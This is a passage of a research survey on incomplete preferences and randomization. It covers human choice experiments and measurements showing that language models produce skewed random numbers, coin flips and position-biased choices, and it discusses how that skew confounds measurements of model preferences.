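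Thirty-nine percent of subjects said at least once that they did not know. Those subjects gave that answer about three times in fifty, and it made up only 2 to 3 percent of all answers. When the experimenters stated the odds of each gamble, the share of subjects who ever gave it was almost the same, at 37 percent, which suggests that uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause.

Subjects distinguished "I don't know" from a tie. More than 90 percent reported a tie when comparing a gamble with itself. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say "I don't know" when the payoffs were far apart. In a test with 200 new people, the experimenters hid one payoff in each gamble. When the hidden amounts differed, 36 percent said they did not know how they ranked the gambles, compared with 3 percent when the hidden amounts were the same and the gambles were otherwise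 identical.

People may also fail to notice that they can't rank two options. When the same subjects had to pick a gamble in every comparison, they reversed 15 percent of the strict preferences they had reported. The reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people had said "I don't know". Counting the reversals as incomparability would raise its share of comparisons from 2 or 3 percent to 16 percent, though some must be ordinary mistakes.

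The method has two weaknesses. A subject with unusual beliefs about the algorithm could gain by misreporting, although Nielsen and Rigotti found little sign that anyone tried. Subjects also cannot teach the algorithm to randomize, as Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions*, so someone who prefers a mixture to both gambles has no accurate answer to give and might choose "I don't know".

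### Answers that no taste for mixing can explain

Halevy and colleagues test for incomparability indirectly. They let people randomize, work out which patterns of answers are consistent with a complete ranking, and look for answers that don't fit any of those patterns.

Their 218 subjects saw pairs of shapes and could bet that the left or the right one was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, subjects reported what chance of winning would make a plain lottery equally good. They could give a single number or a range. If the lottery's chance of winning fell within the range, they would receive the bet or the lottery with equal probability. They also chose directly between the two bets, and could randomize between them at any odds.

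Suppose a subject gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets. At the top of the range, the subject accepts an even mixture of the left bet and a 55 percent lottery, although the lottery alone is available. If the subject's ranking is complete, this mixture must rank at least as high as the lottery. The same is true of an even mixture of the right bet and the lottery. Someone with a taste for mixing should then rank an even mixture of these two mixtures at least as high as the lottery too.

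But one of the two bets must win, so an even mixture of the bets is simply a 50 percent chance of the prize. Mixing that evenly with a 55 percent lottery gives

½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.

Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 55 percent chance of winning it to a 52.5 percent chance, so a person with a complete ranking and a taste for mixing cannot give these answers. A person who could not rank the bet and the lottery could give them without contradiction, because that person can accept a mixture without judging it at least as good as the lottery.

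Subjects randomized between the two bets in 63 percent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 percent of these cases to indifference and 38 percent to a taste for mixing, and find 30 percent inconsistent with both. They interpret that 30 percent as incomparability and call it a lower bound, since people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that a complete ranking would allow. But the figure could also be too high, because the test assumes a weak form of transitivity and that subjects considered each question in isolation. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, since subjects who did well on a quiz about the rules gave inconsistent answers at similar rates.

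The same data count against two of the rival explanations. A simple theory of regret allows only fairly narrow ranges, and 73 percent broke its limits. The model that fitted best in *Stable Randomization* adds a fixed bonus for mixing. That bonus would have to be tiny to explain why subjects often gave a single number, but larger to explain the wide ranges that the same people gave elsewhere.

Two pairs of images link these results to the two-criterion example. One pair showed squares, and the other showed rectangles with nearly the same areas. Subjects bet correctly about equally often on both, 58 percent of the time for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. A person can compare squares by looking at one side of each, but rectangles differ in both length and width. Half of the answers for the squares fitted exact indifference, compared with only 18 percent for the rectangles. The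 share of answers that included a range was 32 percent for the squares and 54 percent for the rectangles.

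## Skewed random numbers and coin flips from language models

In most of the experiments on people, the experimenter or a computer made the random draw. A language model that offers to flip a coin in conversation has to make the draw itself, by writing "heads" or "tails". Several teams have measured the results by asking models for hundreds of draws in independent calls.

Jang and colleagues made 200 requests in each of several formats to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

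| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Share in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

Only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared in the first test. When the researchers asked for a random decimal between 0 and 1, every answer fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

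Forbidding the favourite number did not remove the skew. When the researchers ruled out 42, GPT-4o never picked it but answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. When they ruled out 7, it answered 3 in 71 percent.

The size of the skew depends on the prompt. In another test that asked GPT-4o for a fair coin flip, one side came up in 97.5 percent of calls, so the 85 percent figure describes one prompt, not the model in general.

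### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the odds, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the odds only to pick the likelier answer.

The scores behind the answers show why changing the temperature cannot fix this. With the odds in the prompt, the top answer scored 14.75 higher than the other one. The chances depend on this gap divided by the temperature τ, and a 70/30 split requires that

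14.75 ÷ τ = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85,

so τ would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the less likely answer would still come up only about six times in 10,000. Stating the odds made the problem worse, because without them the gap was 6.5.

Even for the 85 percent coin, where the gap is only 1.73, that setting leaves heads at about 70 percent. High temperatures also damage the text. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that at a temperature of 2, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini followed its number with nonsense in roughly 10 to 15 percent of calls. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) stopped at 1.5 because above that they could no longer find a coin flip in the replies.

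GPT-4o could still describe the distributions it failed to draw from. Jang and colleagues gave it five tasks, including flipping a fair coin and picking a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. When it gave one answer per call, the total variation distance from the target distribution averaged 0.52. When it stated the probabilities or wrote a list of 20 draws, the distance was at most 0.05 on every task. Five other models, including newer ones and ones from other companies, wrote equally accurate lists.

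However, the 20 answers in each list were not independent draws. GPT-4o wrote ten lists for each task, and all ten put the answers in nearly the same order. Its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model was composing a list with the right proportions, which it can only do when the list has more than one answer. The distance was 0.45 in lists of a single flip, but heads and tails came out even in lists of two.

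Giving the model a procedure for drawing at random did not solve the problem either. In one test, GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1 and then answer A if the number was below 0.7. It applied the rule correctly every time, but the numbers it wrote all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Prompting the model to imagine a draw step by step, without writing the steps down, reduced the share of coin flips landing on the more common side to 61 percent but barely helped on the other tasks.

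Longer reasoning does not reliably help. Coronado-Blázquez tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, and found that it sometimes considered about 40 numbers before answering. It proposed rolling imaginary dice, using digits of pi and counting the letters in a word, but its answers were still heavily skewed. It often settled on one number in its reasoning and then gave a different one as its answer. A model could therefore make a fair draw while reasoning and still not use the result.

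### Before and after instruction tuning

Repeated calls only estimate a model's probabilities. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari instead computed them exactly for models whose internal scores are public. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17.

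Ansari compared 15 base models, which had only been through pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions. Every tuned model was further from an even draw than its base model. For numbers from 1 to 30, where the largest possible distance is 0.967, the results included:

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B (smallest increase) | 0.145 | 0.260 |
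| OLMo-2-7B (most even base model) | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-3-4B (largest increase) | 0.135 | 0.966 |

The tuned Gemma model answers 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Its base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share.

Tuning also changed which kinds of numbers the models avoid. In draws from 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 about 92 percent of the probability they would have in an even draw, while the typical tuned model gave them almost none. Base models picked the lowest or highest number only 30 to 60 percent as often as an average number in between, depending on the range, and tuned models almost never picked either.

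People also have favourite numbers. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they combined the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28 percent of 1,770 people had chosen 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, which rules out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3, and leaves 7.

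The tuned models fit this account only in part. Seven was the most common answer from 1 to 10 in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models, and the models avoid endpoints as the account predicts. But they consistently favor odd numbers only in the range from 1 to 100, and they hardly avoid midpoints. Kubovy and Psotka's account does not include an aversion to round numbers, but people may have one. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The larger difference is in how predictable the answers are, since about a quarter of people chose 7, while GPT-4o chose it almost every time.

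Ansari's comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned models received an ordinary chat request while the base models, which do not reliably follow instructions, needed a prompt with worked examples. Jang and colleagues used the same prompt throughout. They took the numerical changes that instruction tuning had made inside a model and added them to the base model in steps. For one Qwen2.5 model, the average distance from the target rose from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and to 0.52 with the changes at 125 percent strength. Training the same base model further on code did not increase the distance.

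Instruction tuning also affects coin flips. Jang and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its more common side 55 percent of the time, while the tuned version did so 91 percent of the time. Larger models can be more skewed. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for numbers from 0 to 10. The 70-billion-parameter versions were further from an even distribution than the 8-billion-parameter versions, both before and after tuning.

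### Several draws in one reply

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) measured how much it helps a model to see its earlier draws. The researchers asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, once in a single reply and once in 1,000 independent calls. A model passed on a distribution if a statistical test detected no difference between its draws and the target. In a single reply, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best model on six. In independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none.

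This standard is demanding with 1,000 draws, since a coin that was four or five percentage points off would fail. But the sizes of the errors are consistent with the pass/fail results. For an even draw between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the answers would have to move on average to match the target. The distance was about 0.01 for the better single replies and usually 0.15 or more in independent calls. For comparison, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25.

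Even balanced answers may not be random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to flip 20 coins and examined the results in stretches of eight. A fair coin switches sides an average of 3.5 times in eight flips. Most of the models switched about five times, even at high temperatures, and rarely produced long runs of the same side. People make the same mistake to a lesser degree, switching on about 60 percent of flips instead of 50.

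West and Potts found a similar pattern with numbers. When tuned models listed ten random numbers from 0 to 10, the most common result was a list with no repeats. A fair draw would produce such a list about once in 650 attempts. The base models repeated numbers about as often as a real random number generator.

The order of the flips matters if an assistant settles several choices in one conversation. More than 94 percent of the sequences that Van Koevering and Kleinberg collected began with heads, and Llama 3 began 97 percent of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. If heads always stands for the first option, that option will nearly always win the first choice and will often lose the second. The totals over 20 choices could look fair even though many of the individual results were predictable.

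### Coin flips in four languages

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss in four languages, with reasoning off. The table gives the share of the more common side in 50 flips:

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
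| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

In about one of every 15 sets of 50 flips, a fair coin lands on the same side at least 64 percent of the time, so seven of these 28 results are compatible with a fair coin. No model had a compatible result in all four languages. Gemini's flips split evenly in Spanish, but all 50 landed on the same side in Chinese.

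The favoured side can also change with the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly answered heads in French. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32 percent of the time in English and 74 percent in Chinese.

A model whose coin flips look fair can still pick numbers very unevenly. In Jang and colleagues' tests of newer models, Gemini 3 Flash gave its more common side in 55.5 percent of 200 calls, which could easily happen with a fair coin, but it answered 42 in 91 percent of its draws from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 spread its numbers more widely. Its most common number, 73, came up in 11 percent of calls, and it used 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 in a typical set of fair draws. However, its coin flips gave one side 69.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side in every coin flip and 47 in every number draw.

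Some models also seem to do better when there are many possible answers. Zheng and colleagues report nearly even results for most models asked for a random four-digit PIN. But with only 50 draws from 10,000 possible codes, this mainly shows that those models rarely repeated a code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, repeatedly gave the same one.

### Where the skew comes from

Human writing is an obvious source for the favourite answers, but models cannot simply be copying the numbers that occur most often. Coronado-Blázquez points out that 1 is the most common first digit in many collections of real-world numbers, yet models hardly ever pick it. On this account, models have learned which numbers people in texts choose when picking at random. West and Potts found some support for this in the Llama 3.1 base models they tested, whose most common answer was already 7.

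The models' tendency to alternate between heads and tails is harder to trace to particular texts. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 web documents and 500,000 Wikipedia articles and found no sequences of ten or more flips written as H and T. A set of 115,000 documents from a statistics forum contained only 13. In larger collections, most strings of these letters came from computer code, and an H was usually followed by another H. The models also alternated too often when assigning imaginary patients to a treatment or control group. This suggests that they learned a general idea of what a random sequence looks like rather than memorizing examples of coin flips.

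Human writing does not explain why the favourites become so dominant after tuning. Jang and colleagues propose that post-training rewards a single best answer. Suppose that training scores each reply without regard to the model's other replies, and gives 7 a slightly higher score than 4. The model then gets the highest total score by answering 7 every time.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model from every stage of training. Its average distance from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The first increase came before any stage that rewarded the model's own answers. A Mistral model that reportedly had no training on human preferences also became more skewed. Rewards may therefore strengthen a tendency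 that training on example answers has already created. Jang and colleagues did not test whether rewarding a varied set of answers would prevent the skew.

Tuning can change a model's favourite number as well as strengthen an existing preference. Ansari found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 in draws from 1 to 30, while the tuned version answered 15 with a probability of 0.993. Across the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning made 17 more likely in ten and less likely in five. A researcher cannot predict a tuned model's favourite from its base model or from the numbers people tend to choose.

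A request for a number from 1 to 100 does not list the options, so their position in the prompt cannot explain why models pick 42. Position matters more when the model chooses from a list. Zheng and colleagues offered models four empty options labelled A to D, and most models favoured C. Replacing such labels with shapes, Greek letters or random strings produced new favourites instead of even choices. Models also position items unevenly in text they write. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions, and it put 47 percent in position B and 5.5 percent in D.

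The order in which a prompt mentions heads and tails can change how often a model starts with heads. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests, a Qwen model began 47 percent of its sequences with heads when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91 percent when it mentioned tails first. GPT-3.5 began with heads more often when heads was mentioned first (76 percent) than when tails was (50 percent), as people do. A correction based on people, or on another model, could therefore make a model's skew worse.

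### How a skewed coin looks like a preference

Suppose the assistant has no preference between the letters and the rosters. In every call it flips its 85 percent coin, with heads meaning the letters, and follows the result.

A researcher who records only which job the assistant did might analyse the choices with a logit model, the economic model of choice whose formula is identical to the one for drawing a token. With two options, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds:

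u_letters − u_rosters = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73.

This number equals the gap between the model's scores for "heads" and "tails", so the researcher has measured the coin's bias and interpreted it as a preference for translation.

More data makes the mistaken estimate look more certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.2 to 2.3 with 100 calls, and from about 1.6 to 1.9 with 1,000. Both intervals exclude zero, which is the correct value if the assistant is indifferent between the two jobs, though no value is correct if the jobs are incomparable.

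The apparent preference would also change with the language of the conversation. At the heads rates that Zheng and colleagues measured, GPT-5.1 would seem to prefer the letters by 1.66 in English and by 0.16 in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus would seem to prefer the rosters in English and the letters in Chinese. For a model that reports the same side on every flip, the formula gives an infinite difference.

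A skewed coin can even reverse a real tendency in the model's choices. Suppose that the assistant asks for a coin in half of the calls and picks a job directly in the other half, choosing the rosters 70 percent of the time when it picks directly. The letters then win in

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 30% = 57.5%

of all calls. The logit model would report a mild preference for the letters, although the assistant favoured the rosters whenever it made the choice without a coin.

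Sweetening tests have a similar problem. Suppose the two jobs are incomparable, and the researcher adds the glossary to the letters. The assistant still asks for a coin, heads still comes up 85 percent of the time, and the letters with the glossary are chosen in 85 percent of the calls. A researcher who looks only at the completed jobs could conclude that the glossary settled the choice, and would miss that the assistant kept asking for a coin, which is the evidence against indifference.

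## Equal options, stated odds and an optional random number tool

In the tests described so far, models were told to give a random answer. In a preference test, a model is asked only which option it would choose, and it must name one even if it has no reason to favour either. Foster studied both situations in six models. In one experiment, the models played a game in which the two options can be equally good. In the other, Foster told them the odds with which to choose each option. In some conditions, the models could call a tool that returned random numbers.

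### A game with equal and unequal payoffs

The game is a form of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested on people in 2001. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. With a base prize of $10, the row player and the column player earn:

| | Column player chooses Left | Column player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
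| Row player chooses Top | $10 × k and $10 | $10 and $20 |
| Row player chooses Bottom | $10 and $20 | $20 and $10 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. When k is 2, the row player earns $20 if the choices are Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise, so Top and Bottom differ only in their labels and positions in the prompt. When k is 4 or 8, Top offers a chance at a larger prize.

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player earns on average

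Top: 10kq + 10(1 − q)

Bottom: 10q + 20(1 − q).

These are equal when q is 1/k. The same calculation for the column player, whose prizes do not depend on k, gives an equilibrium in which the row player chooses Top half the time, however large k is.

Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights. The other three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial, and Foster calls them frontier models. The prompt listed both players' earnings, described the opponent only as "another participant" and did not tell the model to randomize. The dollar amounts were hypothetical.

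Foster counterbalanced the prompts in 12 versions, which used three pairs of letters as labels, attached each letter to each action, and listed the actions in both orders. Each decision came from an independent call. Each public model made 1,440 decisions for every combination of role and k, and each frontier model made 360, across base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

### Always taking the first option

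When payoffs were equal and reasoning was on, all six models nearly always chose the action the prompt listed first when playing as the row player. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The frontier models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

In the pooled results, however, each model seems to mix evenly. Top came first in half of the prompts. If a model takes the first-listed action in a share f of its replies, its overall share of Top is

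½ × f + ½ × (1 − f) = ½,

whatever f is. Gemma 4 chose Top in all 720 replies to prompts that listed Top first, and Bottom in all 720 replies to prompts that listed Bottom first. Together these make exactly 50 percent, the same as a fair coin, although each reply was completely predictable from the prompt.

A researcher can detect this by comparing replies to the same prompt. If a model chooses Top with probability p on a given prompt, two independent replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half for a fair coin. Gemma 4's replies agreed 100 percent of the time, and the other models' replies agreed 94 to 100 percent.

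A tie did not always produce a fixed choice. When the models were column players with equally even payoffs, Gemini's replies to the same prompt agreed only 50 percent of the time and Qwen3.8's 58 percent, while Nemotron's still agreed 100 percent. How consistently the models chose therefore depended on their role as well as on the tie.

The row players stopped following the listing order when the payoffs favoured Top. At k = 8, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the 96 percent that Goeree and Holt found in people. In equilibrium, the row player would choose Top 50 percent of the time.

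The models' written reasoning also changed. At the $100 base prize, Gemma 4 used a form of the word "arbitrary" in 41 percent of its replies as row player when the payoffs were equal, and in about 1 percent at k = 8. For Haiku, the share fell from 37 percent to zero. Qwen3.8 used the word in 98.5 percent of replies at k = 2 and in 70 percent at k = 8. These are only word counts, and for the frontier models Foster had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning. But the counts suggest that several models had detected the tie before they chose the first option.

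Some models also worked out that they should randomize but did not. Foster read 68 replies from the games with unequal payoffs. In all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium odds correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

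### Following stated odds

The second experiment had no opponent or prizes. Foster prompted the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. The experiment used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, again in 12 counterbalanced versions.

When the odds were unequal and reasoning was on, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Jang and colleagues found this preference for the likelier letter in GPT-4o, and Foster's test shows that it persists in newer models that can reason before they answer. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error across the nine probabilities from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

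Most of the error follows from always choosing the likelier letter. Such a chooser is off by 1 point when the stated odds are 99 to 1, by 10 points at 90 to 10, by 25 at 75 to 25 and by 33.3 at two to one. Even if it splits its choices perfectly at equal odds, its average error over the nine probabilities is

2 × (1 + 10 + 25 + 33.3) ÷ 9 ≈ 15.4 points.

Gemini's average was 15.5 points, because it chose the named letter 51 percent of the time at equal odds. But this balance also came from pooling the two listing orders, as Gemini chose the named letter in 35 percent of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 67 percent when it came second. The other five models chose the named letter between 63 and 90 percent of the time.

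The reasoning often included an imagined draw. Gemma 4 described the outcome of an imagined coin, die or random number in about 65 percent of its replies, but it never chose the less likely letter at unequal odds. Fair draws at odds of two to one would have produced that letter in a third of the replies. In 88 percent of its replies, Nemotron wrote that it could not generate a random outcome, and in 82 percent it described an imagined one.

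### Why repeated questions do not work for models

People who know that a question will be repeated can create a lottery by varying their answers, so their answers can reveal whether they wanted one. Foster's results show why a model's answers do not reveal this in the same way.

Suppose the assistant wants an even lottery between the letters and the rosters, and a researcher asks it to choose ten times in independent calls, so it cannot alternate between them. If it always takes the first-listed job and the researcher never changes the order, it names the same job ten times and seems to have a firm preference. If the researcher swaps the order in half the calls, it names each job five times and seems to want a lottery. An assistant that did not want a lottery but also always took the first-listed job would produce the same results in both cases.

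Models can alternate again when they see their earlier answers. In one condition, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds, with its previous choices listed in the prompt. At equal odds, this brought five of the six models to within about five points of 50 percent. Luna's share of the named letter fell from 94 to 55 percent, and Gemma 4's from 74 to 50 percent.

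These five models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, which fair flips would do in only about 12 of 48. Nemotron instead chose the named letter eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 sequences.

In the human design, such regular alternation would still give an even lottery, but it is hard to know why the model alternated. Foster's prompts told the models to mix, so the results do not show whether they would also alternate when asked only for a preference. A list of past answers might lead a model to balance them even if it did not prefer a lottery.

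When told to choose between two options at unequal odds, the frontier models rarely chose the less likely one. Across all the unequal odds, correct draws would have produced it in about 166 of each model's 960 decisions. Haiku chose it 5 times, Gemini 17 times and Luna 25 times, although they could see their previous choices. If one of these models wanted to choose the rosters one time in three, its answers would probably look like a firm preference for the letters.

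Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead matched the stated odds too closely within each sequence. When the stated chance was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. Both models almost never began a sequence with the less likely letter, so their first answer was predictable even here.

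### When models use a random number tool

Foster then repeated both experiments with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Models could request up to four numbers per decision, and had to decide for themselves whether to request any and how to use them. The table compares how well the models followed stated odds with how often they used the tool in the game, where the shares combine both roles:

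| Model | Average error at stated odds, no tool | Average error with tool | Game decisions with a draw, k = 2 | Game decisions with a draw, k = 4 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 99% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 100% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 98% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 96% | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 97% | 94% |

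The remaining errors at stated odds are about what chance alone would produce. With Foster's sample sizes, perfect draws would give an average error of about 2.5 points for the frontier models and 1.3 for the public ones. The models used the tool for nearly every decision in this task and usually chose the named letter when the random number was below its stated probability.

At equal odds, it is harder to tell whether a model followed its draw, because a number such as 0.3 could stand for either letter, depending on the decision rule. Gemma 4 used the opposite rule in 201 of its 480 decisions at equal odds, but in only 31 of 3,840 at unequal odds. This caused no visible bias, as it chose the named letter 48.5 percent of the time overall. But unless a model states its rule in advance, the number and the final answer cannot show whether the draw settled the choice.

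In the game, Gemma 4 almost always requested a random number when the payoffs were equal but rarely when they were unequal. As row player at k = 8, it still chose Top in 99 percent of replies. Haiku used the tool almost every time, and its share of Top fell from 95 to 55 percent. Foster estimated that an opponent who had learned each model's habits could still earn 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models, with no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

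Gemma 4 asked for a draw when it had no reason to favour either action, which resembles the pattern sought in a preference test. This also shows that taking the first option was a fallback, which the model dropped once it had another way to choose. But players in a game have a reason to randomize that is unrelated to ties, since an opponent can exploit predictable choices, and this may explain Haiku's draws at k = 8. The models also gave up nothing by using the tool, so even at k = 2 a request for a number could mean either that the options were tied or that the model had no ranking of them.

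### Whether "always A" expresses indifference

Researchers who measure models' preferences have long known that the order of the options affects the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) interpret this effect as a way for models to express indifference. They gave models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, averaged the answers, and fitted a utility to every outcome.

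On some pairs of options, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose between options it likes equally may pick the same letter each time. As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders, which turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 answer, made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. They also report that GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

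Foster's equal-payoff games give this reading some support, because the models chose a fixed position when the options were tied and abandoned it when one was better. Buchanan and Foster found something similar when they offered models two identical investment portfolios, with GPT-4o giving one label about 99.5 percent of the time. But even if ties usually lead to a fixed letter, a model may also give a fixed letter when the options are not tied.

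Ordinary position bias can produce both of the results in *Utility Engineering*. Suppose the assistant slightly prefers the letters, by 0.3 on the scale of its scores, and has a bias of 3 towards whatever carries the label "A". When the letters are option A, the gap in favour of "A" is 3.3, and the assistant chooses them 96.4 percent of the time. When they are option B, the gap in favour of "A" is 2.7, and it chooses them only 6.3 percent of the time. The average is

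½ × (96.4% + 6.3%) ≈ 51.4%,

which looks like indifference. Without the bias, the assistant would choose the letters 57.4 percent of the time.

Averaging improves the fit here because it cancels much of the bias, whether or not the options are tied. The bias also explains the car example, because only a large enough difference in value outweighs it in both orders. Buchanan and Foster avoid shrinking the preference by correcting the scores before turning them into choices. Half the difference between 3.3 and 2.7 is 0.3, the original preference.

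Their investment experiments test this more directly. Position decided none of the choices where one portfolio was plainly better, 14 percent of those that traded risk against return, and 42 percent of those where the portfolios had equal estimated utility. If choosing by position were strictly a way to express indifference, it should have decided nearly all of the equal pairs, although errors in the estimates could explain some of the shortfall. A position bias would produce this gradual increase as the difference in value shrinks.

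Wording changed the effect too. For two identical portfolios, Gemma 2 split its probability about 60 to 40 between the labels under one prompt and about 91 to 9 under a reworded one. When models explained their reasoning before answering, the position bias grew in three of the four that Buchanan and Foster tested and reversed direction in the fourth. A learned signal of indifference could vary this way, but researchers would then struggle to interpret it.

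Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that many apparently neutral answers disappeared when they changed how they accessed the model. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no clearly correct answer, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because each side was option B in half the trials, counterbalancing produced a result of exactly 50 percent for each side.

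For each dilemma, the researchers checked whether the most common letter was the same in both orders. With fair coin flips, it would match on about 34 percent of dilemmas, allowing for ties in the counts. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little room to reason, the letter matched on all 18, and the model's average choice was close to an even split. Through another connection with reasoning on, the letter matched on only four, and the model's choices averaged about 82 to 18 in favour of one side. The fixed letter was a poor guide to what the model would choose once it considered the options. Won and colleagues do not treat the answers given with reasoning on as the model's true values, and reasoning may have created some of the leanings.

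### Whether a fixed letter could hide incomparability

The car example also leaves open whether GPT-4o could rank the car against $3,000 at all. A sweetening test would raise the money only slightly, say to $3,010. Raising it to $10,000 could settle the choice even if the car and $3,000 were incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues write that the model lacks a strong opinion on "intermediate trade-offs", but exact indifference could explain this for only one such sum.

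Smaller steps would test for exact indifference, but they wouldn't distinguish incomparability from position bias, because either could keep the answer fixed over a range of sums. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a similar test using better and worse versions they wrote of 100 items from *Utility Engineering*. Each item had seven versions, which the researchers compared with 30 other statements in both orders. They then checked whether models chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

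The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed this check in 41 percent of the series with reasoning off and 59 percent with reasoning on. A series failed if it had even one small reversal among the seven versions. But a series that stayed at 50 percent for several steps would pass, even though exact indifference cannot explain it. The pass rate therefore measures how orderly the choices are and doesn't show whether the model can rank the options.

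Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness, meaning confident and consistent choices, as a rough measure of how complete a model's preferences are. But someone who is indifferent between every pair of options has complete preferences and no reason to choose consistently, while a completion rule can make someone with incomplete preferences perfectly decisive. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a related point using a formal model of people's choices, in which forced answers erase the thresholds that separate indifference and inner conflict from a clear preference.

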